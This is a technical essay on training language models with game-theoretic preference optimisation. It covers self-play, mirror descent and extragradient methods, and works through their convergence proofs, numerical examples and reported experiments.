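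To find what this policy looks like, hold the opponent at π'. The player chooses π to maximise the average of P(y beats π') − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over its own answers. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot help, so P(y beats π') − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) must take the same value for every y. At equilibrium π' is π itself, and rearranging gives

log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + P(y beats π)/β + constant,

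where the constant makes the probabilities add to one. Unlike the solution for a fixed reward model, this equation has π on both sides, so it does not give the answer directly. An algorithm has to find a policy that reproduces itself when put through the right-hand side. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* identifies the solution as the quantal response equilibrium of McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), a model from economics in which players choose better options more often, but not always.

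For the A, B, C example with a reference policy that gives each answer a third, solving the equation numerically gives:

| Policy | A | B | C | Exploitability without penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.033 |
| Equilibrium at β = 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.028 |
| Equilibrium at β = 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.025 |
| Equilibrium at β = 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.004 |
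| Equilibrium with no penalty | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 |

In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) object to regularised methods because this exploitability remains however long training continues.

The definition of J also limits how often an opponent can beat the regularised equilibrium. Because the equilibrium guarantees a payoff of one half against every opponent, an opponent that always answers y can win at most 1/2 + β log(1/π_ref(y)) of the time. With three equally likely answers and β = 0.01, that is 51%. The limit is looser for text. Munos and colleagues used β = 0.008 in their summarisation experiments. At that value, a summary of 50 tokens (words or word fragments), each with probability one half under the reference policy, could win up to 78% of the time without contradicting the theorem. So hardly any *likely*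 answer can beat the unique equilibrium by much, which is weaker than the original aim of a policy that nothing beats.

### Both players are policies

The preference function sets the payoffs, and neither policy can change it. The two-timescale argument concerned a policy and an evaluator that both learn. Nash learning avoids that problem by fixing the evaluator, so it doesn't show how to control an evaluator that learns. When one policy plays both sides, the opponent changes only because the policy does. Even when the opponent differs from the current policy, it is derived from existing policies and does not learn separately. In the Nash-MD algorithm, for example, the opponent is a blend of the current and reference policies.

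The evaluator is stationary because its training has stopped, not because the problem is posed as a game. Freezing a reward model would also have removed the second learner, and would have left an easier problem with an explicit solution and no opponent. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, observe that most analyses in this area assume the game is fixed and known, and address only how quickly an algorithm can compute its equilibrium.

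Munos and colleagues have a good reply, which is that a preference function is much safer to freeze. They prove that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward model, trained on pairs of answers drawn from a policy π, exactly reproduces each answer's win rate against π. It therefore ranks answers by how well they do against whatever policy supplied the data. In the example, this makes the top score depend on the mix of answers in the comparisons:

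| Share of A, B, C in the data | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.45 | B |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.31 | A |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.56 | C |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.49 | B |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | three-way tie |

Suppose a developer starts with a policy that gives A, B and C equal probability, moves it most of the way to the top-scoring answer, then collects new comparisons from the policy and refits the reward model. If the developer repeats these steps, the policy will move to B, then A, then C, then back to B. This happens even though every refit is perfect, with unlimited data, and the annotators' preferences never change. The reward model gives all three answers equal scores only at the equilibrium mixture.

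The ideal preference function has the same values in every row (0.65, 0.75 and 0.60). Munos and colleagues conclude that developers can keep a preference function between rounds and add new comparisons to it, whereas they would have to relearn a reward model completely.

I find this convincing as an argument about the ideal function, but it assumes that the data contain every relevant pair and that the network can fit them all. With finite data, the fitted function is accurate where comparisons are plentiful. For pairs that nobody compared, the network can only extrapolate, and which pairs those are depends on the policy that generated the data. Munos and colleagues expect this dependence to be much weaker than for a reward model, but they do not measure it in their experiments. They report that, after training on the same 92,820 comparisons of summaries, a preference function reached a peak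 agreement of about 78% with human judgments on test data, against 76% for a reward model of the same size. The advantage is small, and we can't infer from it how either would perform on answers from a policy that has since changed.

The policy's influence on its own training data can severely slow learning. Nan and colleagues study INPO, a method that repeatedly samples pairs of answers from the current policy and updates it on the resulting comparisons. They construct a game in which the informative answers are so rare under the reference policy that the number of samples needed grows exponentially in 1/β. By their bound, at β = 0.01 even nine billion samples would leave at least a 50% chance that the duality gap has not started to approach zero. This is a worst case, and at β = 0.1 the same bound rules out almost nothing. But it shows that fixing the human preferences is not enough for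 the learner to know the game.

Munos and colleagues also describe a variant with no fitted preference function, in which people compare the policy's answers as it produces them. The payoffs are then as stable as the people's preferences, but every update needs fresh human labels. It is cheaper to fit a preference function and refit it as the policy reaches new kinds of answers. Each refit changes the game's payoffs using data that depend on the policy, so the evaluator is again a second learner.

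## Self-play methods whose average policy converges

If the preference function is fixed and correct, a simple way to look for its equilibrium is to have a policy play against itself, repeatedly shift probability towards the answers that win, and average the policies from all the rounds. Three methods published in 2024 take this approach. Their theorems are about the average policy, but in practice each method outputs a single policy rather than the average.

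### From regret to equilibrium

Let two learners play T rounds, the first using policies π_1 to π_T and the second π'_1 to π'_T. The first learner's regret, its shortfall from the best fixed answer in hindsight, is

R = max over y of Σ P(y beats π'_t) − Σ P(π_t beats π'_t).

Let π̄' be the mixture that picks one of the second learner's T policies at random for each answer. The win rate against a mixture is the average of the win rates against its parts, so Σ P(y beats π'_t) equals T · P(y beats π̄'). The second learner's regret R' has the same form, with the first learner's mixture π̄ as the opponent. The two learners' actual winnings add up to one in every round, so adding the regrets and dividing by T gives

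(R + R') / T = [max P(y beats π̄') − 1/2] + [max P(y beats π̄) − 1/2].

The two brackets are the exploitabilities of the two mixtures, and neither can be negative. A learner is no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than T whatever its opponent does. If both learners are no-regret, both mixtures approach equilibrium.

Swamy and colleagues show by induction that self-play needs only one learner. Two copies of the same algorithm that start from the same policy get the same payoffs because the game is symmetric, so they make the same update and stay identical. Each copy then wins exactly half the time, and the exploitability of π̄ is R/T.

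It remains to find an algorithm with low regret. Multiplicative weights raises the probability of each answer according to its current win rate:

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp(η P(y beats π_t)) / Z_t,

where Z_t makes the probabilities add to one. After T updates, the probability of y is π_1(y) · exp(η Σ P(y beats π_t)) divided by the product of all the Z_t. Since no probability exceeds one, the numerator is at most that product. Win rates lie between 0 and 1 and average one half under π_t, so by a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) each Z_t is at most exp(η/2 + η²/8). Taking logarithms and dividing by ηT gives

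P(y beats π̄) − 1/2 ≤ log(1/π_1(y)) / (ηT) + η/8.

A large η makes the first term small and the second large. With N answers and a uniform start, the best choice is η = √(8 log N / T), which bounds exploitability by √(log N / (2T)). Reaching exploitability ε therefore takes about log N / (2ε²) rounds. For three answers and ε = 0.01, that is about 5,500 rounds, with η = 0.04.

Text needs many more rounds. If each token of a 50-token summary has probability one half under the starting policy, it takes about 173,000 rounds to guarantee that the summary beats the mixture at most 51% of the time. Optimistic updates, which use recent payoffs to predict the next ones, can improve the rate to 1/T. *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha, 2026) proves this for a sufficiently small constant step size.

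### The latest policy spirals outwards

None of this makes π_T a good policy. Substituting the update into the KL divergence from the equilibrium π* to the current policy gives

KL(π*, π_{t+1}) − KL(π*, π_t) = log Z_t − η P(π* beats π_t).

If the equilibrium uses every answer, every answer wins exactly half the time against it, so P(π* beats π_t) is one half. The change is then

log Σ π_t(y) exp(η (P(y beats π_t) − 1/2)).

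The exponents average zero under π_t and the exponential function is convex, so the sum is at least one and its logarithm is never negative. If π_t gives every answer some probability, the logarithm is zero only when every answer has the same win rate against π_t, in which case π_t is already an equilibrium. So no step size, fixed or shrinking, can bring the latest policy closer to π* in KL divergence than it was at the start.

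In the A, B, C example, A beats B 65% of the time, B beats C 75% and C beats A 60%. Starting from the uniform policy with η = 1, the first updates are:

| Updates | A | B | C | KL(π*, π_t) | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.0690 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 0.339 | 0.344 | 0.317 | 0.0696 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 0.345 | 0.354 | 0.301 | 0.0702 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.353 | 0.362 | 0.285 | 0.0709 | 0.026 |
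| 4 | 0.362 | 0.369 | 0.269 | 0.0715 | 0.028 |
| Equilibrium | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0 | 0 |

B gains the most at first because it has the highest win rate against a uniform opponent, although its equilibrium share is only 0.2. Its share peaks at about 0.38 after seven updates, by which time A is winning more. Exploitability falls for two updates and then rises, so a short run can look like progress. Near the equilibrium, a full turn takes about 73 updates at this step size and increases the KL divergence by about 70%. Smaller steps only slow this outward spiral. At η = 0.1, a turn takes about 725 updates and increases the divergence by about 6%.

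Swamy and colleagues point out that each update is a reinforcement learning step whose reward model is the win rate against the current policy. This reward model is always up to date, as if it adapted infinitely fast, yet the policy still spirals. For the two-timescale argument, this means that a reward model that adapts faster would not help, because the policy's own dynamics cause the spiral.

Whether the latest policy spirals depends on the preferences. If one answer beats all the others, the latest policy converges to it when the step size is small enough. Swamy and colleagues prove that the average policy's error also shrinks faster, like 1/T up to logarithmic factors, when one policy beats every other by more than a fixed margin and no two of the others differ by more than that margin.

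### Three algorithms from 2024

Swamy and colleagues propose Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO) for tasks with many successive decisions, such as controlling a robot. In its idealised form, SPO applies multiplicative weights to the choice of action after every possible history. They prove that the mixture of all T policies has an error of at most 8H√(log|A| / T), where H is the number of decisions per attempt and |A| is the number of possible actions.

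The practical version replaces the exact update with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It scores each attempt by its win rate against a queue of 10 to 100 recent attempts and returns the policy that does best on validation data.

One of their experiments shows how much that last change can matter. A simulated four-legged robot walks on a plane, and each finishing point loses to points in the 45-degree slice ahead of it. The equilibrium spreads finishing points evenly around a circle. During training, the robot's finishing point moved round in full circles, so its behaviour matched the equilibrium only on average. A policy saved at any one moment would presumably lose to a rival that finished slightly further round.

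Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) independently developed a similar method for language models, SPPO, in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. SPPO trains each new policy so that log(π / π_t) matches ηP(y beats π_t) − log Z_t for answers sampled from π_t. If the network can fit this target exactly and η is of order 1/√T, the duality gap of the mixture is of order 1/√T.

The version Wu and colleagues trained differs in several ways. It runs for three iterations with η = 1,000 and replaces log Z_t with the constant η/2. It samples five answers per prompt and trains on only the best and the worst. They report results for the model from each iteration, not for the mixture.

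The size of η matters because the theorem assumes small steps. In the A, B, C example, three exact updates at η = 1,000 would produce a policy that almost always answers B, then one that almost always answers A, then A again. C beats this final policy 60% of the time, whereas no answer beats the uniform starting policy more than 53% of the time. An equal mixture of the three new policies would do better than the last one, losing to any answer at most 55% of the time. Real training probably takes much smaller steps, because each iteration makes only one pass over about 20,000 prompts. But the actual step then depends on the optimiser's settings, which the theorem does not cover.

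Wu and colleagues used SPPO to train a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's. The model's win rate, adjusted for answer length, rose from 17.1% to 24.8%, 26.9% and 28.5% over three iterations. A repeated version of Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation (DPO) peaked at 24.2% in the same set-up. *S-SPPO* (2026) is a more recent variant of SPPO.

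Wu and colleagues also found that each new model beat its predecessor according to the preference model used in training. This is weak evidence of convergence, because every policy also beats the one before it in a cycle from B to A to C and back to B.

In the third method, *Direct Nash Optimization*, Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) use the same ideal update but learn it by comparing pairs of answers, so that Z_t cancels. They prove that the policies converge to equilibrium on average and that the learned policy stays close to the ideal update when there are enough data of the right kind. They also prove that each ideal policy beats its predecessor by at least KL(π_{t+1}, π_t)/η. The same caution applies to this last result, since the first update in the table above beats the uniform policy 50.1% of the time while moving away from equilibrium.

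The practical algorithm is closer to repeated DPO. GPT-4 rates several of the current policy's answers and one of its own, and the policy trains only on pairs with a large difference in rating. Training a seven-billion-parameter model this way raised its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 7% to 33%. This gain includes the effect of learning from a stronger model's answers, which the self-play theorem does not cover.

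### Direct Nash Optimization in practice

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) published an independent reimplementation of the practical algorithm. They used two starting models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, and divided about 64,000 prompts among three iterations. For each prompt, GPT-4o rated five answers from the current policy and one of its own on a scale from 0 to 6. A winning answer needed at least 5 points and normally a lead of at least 2. Each iteration also reused some pairs from earlier ones, a practice they call look-back.

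Length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4o rose at every iteration:

| Model | Start | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7% | 39.0% | 41.6% | 45.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8% | 9.9% | 13.6% | 18.4% |

Mistral's score against an older opponent, GPT-4-0613, levelled off after the second iteration (38.7%, then 38.2%). The average length of its answers grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters. When larger open-weight models from the same families replaced GPT-4o as the raters, Llama's gain against GPT-4o was 62% as large, and Mistral's was 82% as large.

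In a separate set of Llama runs, the full method had a length-adjusted win rate of 43.9%. Removing GPT-4o's own answers from the training pairs reduced this to 37.0%, leaving less than half of the gain over the starting model. Varying the number of sampled answers from one to seven changed the rate by at most 2.1 points. So GPT-4o's answers seem to contribute more than extra self-play samples do, although removing those answers hardly changed the win rate without length adjustment (41.8% to 40.9%).

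Removing look-back lowered the score by 9.9 points compared with a matched run. Tsai and colleagues suggest that a model may return to previously penalised behaviour once training no longer includes earlier pairs. Cycling would produce the same pattern, but they examined only the overall scores. Reusing old pairs also differs from averaging old policies.

They also note that the loss in the theory differs from the one in the practical algorithm. DPO treats the better answer as certain to win, whereas the theory's target for a pair is σ of the difference between two win rates. That difference is at most 1, so the target is at most σ(1), or about 0.73. Rescaling can bring the target closer to one, but a large difference on a six-point rating scale only roughly approximates a large difference in win rate.

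All the results come from single runs, and GPT-4o served as teacher, judge and one of the opponents. The experiments support the practical recipe as a way to raise benchmark scores. They do not test the equilibrium guarantee, because Tsai and colleagues never evaluated the mixture of policies.

### More than two players

In games with more than two players, or whose payoffs do not add to a constant, no-regret learning generally guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a joint distribution over all players' actions from which no player would gain by committing to one fixed action in advance. Ha shows that the gap for the average joint play equals the largest individual regret divided by T.

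A coarse correlated equilibrium may depend on coordination. Suppose a traffic light shows green to one of two drivers and red to the other, and each driver gets green half the time. Neither driver gains by ignoring it. If each instead went half the time independently, they would enter the crossing together a quarter of the time, and if a crash is bad enough, each would do better by always waiting. Averaging the players' strategies separately discards the coordination, so the averages need not form a Nash equilibrium.

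Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, say that their n-player method inherits the convergence guarantees of two-player methods. They support this by citing Freund and Schapire's two-player result and general work on no-regret learning. They prove that each update has a unique solution and that a simpler loss leads to the same update, but neither result shows that repeated updates reach an n-player Nash equilibrium.

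The claim is true in the narrower case where all players start from the same policy and share one preference function. In their idealised update, each player takes the geometric mean of its opponents' policies and reweights answers according to their average win rate against those opponents. The players' policies therefore stay identical, so the geometric mean is π_t and the update reduces to two-player multiplicative weights for any n. The average policy converges by the earlier argument. If payoffs are averages of pairwise win rates, the players are also at an approximate Nash equilibrium of the n-player game when they all play this average policy.

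However, Wu, Huang and colleagues use a general objective that scores an answer against all the opponents' answers at once. This payoff may not be linear in a policy that several opponents share, so the average payoff against π_1 to π_T can differ from the payoff against their mixture. Low regret then no longer guarantees convergence to an equilibrium. The idealised update also omits the objective's KL penalty towards the reference policy. They acknowledge that they have no convergence guarantee for players with different preference functions.

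The practical method uses earlier versions of the policy as opponents, runs for three iterations and outputs the last policy. With a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, it scored 57.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 56.1% for INPO, the two-player method that Nan and colleagues analysed. Going from two players to three raised the score from 54.3% to 57.3%, and a fourth added only 0.15 points. Extra opponents may well make training steadier, but a benefit from playing against past policies is separate from convergence to an n-player equilibrium.

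## Mirror descent methods whose final policy converges

Under multiplicative weights, the latest policy spirals away from equilibrium because nothing pulls it back. Several algorithms add a KL penalty to supply that pull and make the latest policy converge.

### Mirror descent and the Nash-MD step

Each step of gradient ascent is a compromise: the new point should improve a linear approximation of the objective but stay close to the old point in squared distance. Mirror descent allows other measures of closeness. With KL divergence as the distance, and a payoff g(y) for each answer, the update is

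π_{t+1} = argmax over π of η Σ π(y) g(y) − KL(π, π_t).

The solution is π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η g(y)), where ∝ means "proportional to". If g(y) is the win rate of y against π_t, this update is multiplicative weights.

Nash-MD, which Munos and colleagues introduced, changes both the starting point of the step and the opponent:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy: m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ).
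2. Find each answer's win rate against the mixture, P(y beats m_t).
3. Take a multiplicative step from the mixture: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) · exp(η P(y beats m_t)).

The mixture is geometric, meaning that it averages log-probabilities. Here is one step in the A, B, C example with a uniform reference policy, β = 0.1 and η = 1:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
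| Mixture | 0.576 | 0.309 | 0.115 |
| Win rate against the mixture | 0.535 | 0.442 | 0.480 |
| Next policy | 0.596 | 0.291 | 0.113 |

Mixing moves every probability towards one third, and the multiplicative step then gives A back some of the probability it lost. The regularised equilibrium π*_β is about (0.44, 0.32, 0.24) here. The KL divergence from π*_β to the policy falls from 0.093 to 0.077 in this one step.

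### Where the bound comes from

The proof has two inequalities. Mixing gives

KL(π*_β, m_t) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL(π*_β, π_t) + ηβ [KL(π*_β, π_ref) − KL(m_t, π_ref)],

and the multiplicative step gives

KL(π*_β, π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π*_β, m_t) + η [1/2 − P(π*_β beats m_t)] + 2η².

When we add them, the two square brackets combine into η [1/2 − J(π*_β, m_t)], where J is the payoff with both KL penalties. The regularised equilibrium guarantees itself at least one half against any opponent, including m_t, so this term is never positive and we can drop it. That leaves

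KL(π*_β, π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL(π*_β, π_t) + 2η².

The terms combine because each step starts from m_t and also uses it as the opponent. Mixing leaves a penalty term for m_t, and playing against m_t gives the matching win rate.

With a constant step size, this bound stalls at 2η/β, where the shrinkage and the added 2η² balance. Munos and colleagues therefore let the step size fall as η_t = 2/(β(t + 2)). At t = 0 this makes ηβ equal to one, so the mixture is the reference policy itself and the starting policy drops out of the bound. The recursion then gives KL(π*_β, π_1) ≤ 2/β². If the error at step t is at most 8/(β²(t + 1)), the recursion bounds the next error by

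t/(t + 2) · 8/(β²(t + 1)) + 8/(β²(t + 2)²) ≤ 8/(β²(t + 2)),

and by induction the error at step T is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)).

At β = 0.1, the bound falls to 0.01 after about 80,000 steps. By Pinsker's inequality, which relates KL divergence to differences in probability, any opponent's win rate against the policy is then within 7 percentage points of its win rate against π*_β. The bound is loose for small problems. In the A, B, C example, the uniform policy already has an error of 0.031, and the theorem guarantees a smaller error only after about 26,000 steps.

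### Playing against the current policy

Ordinary online mirror descent, applied to the regularised game, starts its step from the same mixture but plays against the current policy:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) · exp(η P(y beats π_t)).

Munos and colleagues considered the difference between convergence of the final policy and convergence of the average policy important. The standard regret analysis of online mirror descent covers only the average policy, and they did not expect the final policy to converge under pure self-play.

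The final policy of online mirror descent converges if the step size η is small enough. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) proved in *COMAL* that for η up to β/(β² + 1/2), each step multiplies the error by at most 1 − ηβ/2. At the largest allowed step size, a hundredfold reduction takes 468 steps at β = 0.1 and about 46,000 at β = 0.01. This convergence is linear, so it eventually overtakes Nash-MD's 1/T guarantee, and it shows that playing against Nash-MD's mixture policy is not necessary. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, use a similar linear guarantee from 2022 for magnetic mirror descent, an equivalent update in which the reference policy is the "magnet" that the current policy is pulled toward. The step count still grows as 1/β², but extragradient methods such as EGPO reduce this growth.

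MTPO, a 2024 method for multi-turn conversations, uses the same update. Munos and colleagues report that the convergence rate of its last policy depends on the inverse of the smallest positive probability under the reference policy. For a 50-token answer whose tokens each have probability one half, that inverse is about 10^15. Liu and colleagues' bound has no such term, so for single answers the dependence seems to come from the proof rather than the update.

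INPO turns the update into a regression. For each pair of answers that it samples and compares, it fits the new policy so that log(π(winner)/π(loser)) is close to

ηβ · log(π_ref(winner)/π_ref(loser)) + (1 − ηβ) · log(π_t(winner)/π_t(loser)) + η/2.

When two answers are closely matched, either may win, so the η/2 terms largely cancel over repeated comparisons. The preference part of a pair's target averages η(P(y beats y') − 1/2), and the best fit over all pairs is exactly the mirror descent update. INPO therefore does not need to estimate an answer's win rate against the whole policy, which would take many comparisons.

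INPO's original analysis gives a 1/T rate for the last policy if log(π_t/π_ref) stays bounded throughout training. Liu and colleagues point out that this is a direct assumption about the policies the algorithm will produce. The condition is easy to verify for exact updates that start at the reference policy. Each step shrinks the difference between two answers' log-ratios by the factor 1 − ηβ and then adds at most η, so the difference never exceeds 1/β. This argument doesn't cover an imperfectly trained network, so there the bound has to be assumed.

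### Nash-MD on summaries

The language-model version of Nash-MD differs in several ways from the algorithm in the theorem. The exact update requires solving an optimisation problem, and Munos and colleagues remark that a faithful implementation would need two timescales, with many gradient steps taken while the mixture is held fixed before it is updated. They take a single gradient step instead. They also mix the two models one token at a time, by averaging their logits (the scores from which a model computes its next-token probabilities). This gives a different distribution from the geometric mixture of whole answers, and they leave the effect of this difference to future work.

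They also tune the mixing weight separately from β. A weight of 0 is self-play, while a weight of 1 trains a best response to the reference policy, here the supervised model from which every run started. PaLM 2 Large judged the resulting summaries in pairs:

| Mixing weight | Win rate against ordinary RLHF | Against self-play | Against best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% | 50.0% | 78.9% |
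| 0.125 | 59.8% | 59.2% | 83.7% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% | 50.4% | 80.4% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% | 54.5% | 81.3% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 49.9% | 83.9% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% | 45.1% | 79.0% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% | 31.0% | 65.8% |
| 1 (best response) | 14.8% | 21.1% | 50.0% |

Weights from 0.125 to 0.375 beat both extremes, self-play and best response. It makes sense that best response does worse, since a policy that has only learned to beat a weak, fixed opponent may not do well against better ones. The advantage over self-play is less certain. As the weight increases, it drops from 9.2 points to 0.4 and then rises to 4.5, which looks more like variation between runs than a smooth effect of mixing.

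The theorem does not explain the advantage either. Its mixing weight is ηβ = 2/(t + 2), which is 0.125 at step 14 and 0.002 at step 1,000, so the opponent it prescribes is nearly identical to the current policy for most of the run.

Munos and colleagues decline to say whether their approach is better than ordinary RLHF. The RLHF run used a reward model and the others used a preference function, so the quality of these evaluators affects the comparison. The researchers also did not tune each method's settings. Their stated aim was to show that the approach can work in practice.

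### When preferences are close to a ranking

The bounds so far do not account for some preference functions being easier than others. For example, suppose each answer y has a score f(y) such that P(y beats y') − 1/2 = f(y) − f(y'). The opponent's choice then shifts all of a player's payoffs by the same amount, so it cannot affect which answer is best, and the game reduces to maximising the fixed reward f.

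Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, prove a rate that uses this. Let d be the largest error left after fitting such scores as closely as possible. In each round of their algorithm, the opponent plays its penalised best response to the policy, and the policy then takes a mirror descent step against that opponent. With the best step size, the KL error shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + β²/d² per round. Earlier bounds have the largest winning margin in place of d.

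In the A, B, C example, the best scores leave an error of d = 1/6 on every pair, and the largest margin is 0.25. At β = 0.1, the new bound gives 15 rounds for a hundredfold reduction, compared with 32 if the largest margin replaces d. The gain is much greater for transitive preferences. Three answers with Bradley-Terry rewards of 0, 1 and 2 have a largest margin of 0.38 but a d of only 0.027, so the count falls from 70 rounds to 2. When d is less than β, the method can drop the term that keeps the policy near its previous version, and the policy and its opponent can alternate best responses.

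The best step size is hard to set in practice because it depends on d, which nobody can compute exactly over all possible texts, although Koriyama and Liang show how to estimate it within a constant factor. Another difficulty is that the opponent's best response has a simple formula only when the policy is a table. A neural opponent would have to train almost to completion in every round, which brings back the separation of timescales inside the algorithm.

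Koriyama and Liang's main proposal replaces the game with a Markov chain. Given a current answer y', it samples the next answer y with probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp((P(y beats y') − 1/2)/β), and repeats. The chain converges geometrically from any start, again at a rate governed by d, but its limit is not the Nash equilibrium. In the A, B, C example at β = 0.1, the chain converges to (0.376, 0.339, 0.285), noticeably closer to uniform than the regularised equilibrium. Koriyama and Liang prove that the two limits agree to first order when d/β is small, so the choice between them matters little for nearly transitive preferences. Both are then close to the solution of ordinary RLHF with each answer's average margin as its reward.

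### Moving the reference policy

Converging faster to π*_β does not make π*_β a better policy. In the A, B, C example at β = 0.1, π*_β is still about three quarters as exploitable as the uniform starting policy.

A smaller β would reduce this bias but slow the algorithm. COMAL and Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO) keep β fixed and move the reference policy. They solve the regularised game, make the solution the new reference policy, and repeat. Let π be the new solution, π_ref the old reference policy and π* an equilibrium of the original game. Liu and colleagues prove that

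KL(π*, π) ≤ KL(π*, π_ref) − KL(π, π_ref),

so as long as the reference policy keeps moving, it keeps getting closer to π*. The reason is that π is a penalised best response to itself, while π* wins at least half the time against π. Multiplicative weights responds to the old policy instead, which is why it drifts outwards. Once the reference policy stops moving, the penalty no longer pulls in any direction, and the policy is an equilibrium of the original game.

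The choice of β now affects the cost but not the destination. Near the equilibrium of the A, B, C example, a linear approximation shows that each move of the reference policy divides the KL error by 1 + 0.0075/β². Combining this with Liu and colleagues' bound for the inner problem gives a rough idea of the total work:

| β | Moves for a hundredfold reduction | Inner steps per move | Total steps |
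|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 617 | 12 | about 7,400 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 468 | about 4,200 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 46,000 | about 92,000 |

The inner column gives the number of steps that guarantees a hundredfold reduction in the inner error. A very weak penalty makes each game slow to solve, but the reference policy hardly moves if the penalty is very strong.

The general theorems are weaker than this example might suggest. Liu and colleagues prove that COMAL's policies converge to an equilibrium of the original game, but they give no rate for the moves. They also assume that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every answer the starting model can produce. They call this assumption mild, but it is very strong for text. A language model normally gives some probability to every string, including gibberish, so every string would have to win exactly half the time against the equilibrium policy. Wang and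 colleagues require only that the initial reference policy gives every answer positive probability.

Liu and colleagues also allow inexact inner solutions, provided that the error at move t shrinks like 1/t⁴. The constant in this bound is tiny. With three answers that start out equally likely and an equilibrium of (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), the error allowed at the first move is about 4 × 10^(−26). Because exact updates converge linearly, they could reach this tolerance in about 5,600 steps at β = 0.1, but updates from sampled comparisons would be far too noisy.

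The linear convergence that Wang and colleagues describe for MPO applies only within each regularised game. For the original game, they prove convergence without a rate. In that proof, the number of steps between updates to the reference policy grows without limit, so the proof doesn't cover the fixed schedule used in practice. They also derive a duality gap of order 1/√N after N such updates, but the derivation uses squared distance and requires a smoothness that KL divergence lacks near zero probabilities. So neither method has a proven rate to the original equilibrium under the KL penalty that language models use.

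### Tests of a moving reference

Liu and colleagues first tested COMAL on a preference cycle in which B beats A 90% of the time, C beats B 90% of the time, and A beats C 80% of the time. As the theory predicts, mirror descent without a penalty, SPPO and repeated DPO all cycled, while INPO converged to a point away from the original equilibrium and COMAL reached the equilibrium itself.

They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model for up to 42 iterations, far more than the three that were common at the time, using the same preference model for training and final evaluation. After INPO's progress stalled, COMAL moved the reference policy at the start of the third pass through the data. COMAL's best checkpoint beat the best checkpoints of two INPO runs 51.3% and 55.2% of the time. With 805 test prompts, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so the narrower win could easily be chance.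 A win rate above one half against seven saved models is also weak evidence about exploitability, because measuring that would require training a new opponent to beat the policy.

Wang and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to give safer answers, comparing MPO with a version whose reference policy stayed fixed. MPO, which updates its reference policy during training, did clearly better. This fits the theory, but there is also a simpler explanation. A fixed reference policy keeps the model near its starting behaviour, so any method that loosens this constraint can gain more on the training objective, whether or not it approaches an equilibrium.

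Another of their comparisons is more troubling for the theory, because two forms of the KL penalty that are mathematically equivalent under exact updates gave different results. One form adds the penalty as a separate loss, and the other deducts it from the reward. From a common start of 6.4, the harmfulness score assigned by a separate model (lower is safer) fell to −11.4 with the first form and −4.8 with the second after three rounds. The penalty strength also differed between the runs, so the gap is not purely an effect of the implementation. Still, Wang and colleagues conclude that deducting the penalty from the reward performs much worse in practice, and a convergence theorem for the exact update gives a developer no basis for choosing between the two.

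## Extragradient and optimistic methods

Mirror descent needs a small step size because it responds to the opponent's current policy, which has changed by the time the response takes effect. Extragradient and optimistic methods respond to a prediction of the opponent's next policy, so they can take larger steps. In many games, they also converge without a KL penalty.

### A trial step in the bilinear game

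In the bilinear game x' = −y, y' = x, the direction of movement is always at right angles to the line joining the current point to the equilibrium at (0, 0), so a straight step ends farther from the equilibrium. From (1, 0) with step size η = 0.5, the plain update moves to (1, 0.5), which increases the distance from 1 to about 1.12.

The extragradient method treats (1, 0.5) as a trial point. It computes the direction there, (−0.5, 1), then returns to (1, 0) and takes its real step in that direction. It lands at (0.75, 0.5), a distance of 0.90 from the origin. The direction at the trial point is turned further round the circle, so from (1, 0) it points partly inwards.

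Each plain step multiplies the squared distance by 1 + η², while each extragradient step multiplies it by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 when η < 1. At η = 0.1, a hundred plain steps increase the distance by 64%, and a hundred extragradient steps reduce it by 39%. These results assume that both players move at the same speed. If y moves κ times as fast as x, the condition η < 1 becomes η√κ < 1, so separating the timescales only lowers the largest usable step.

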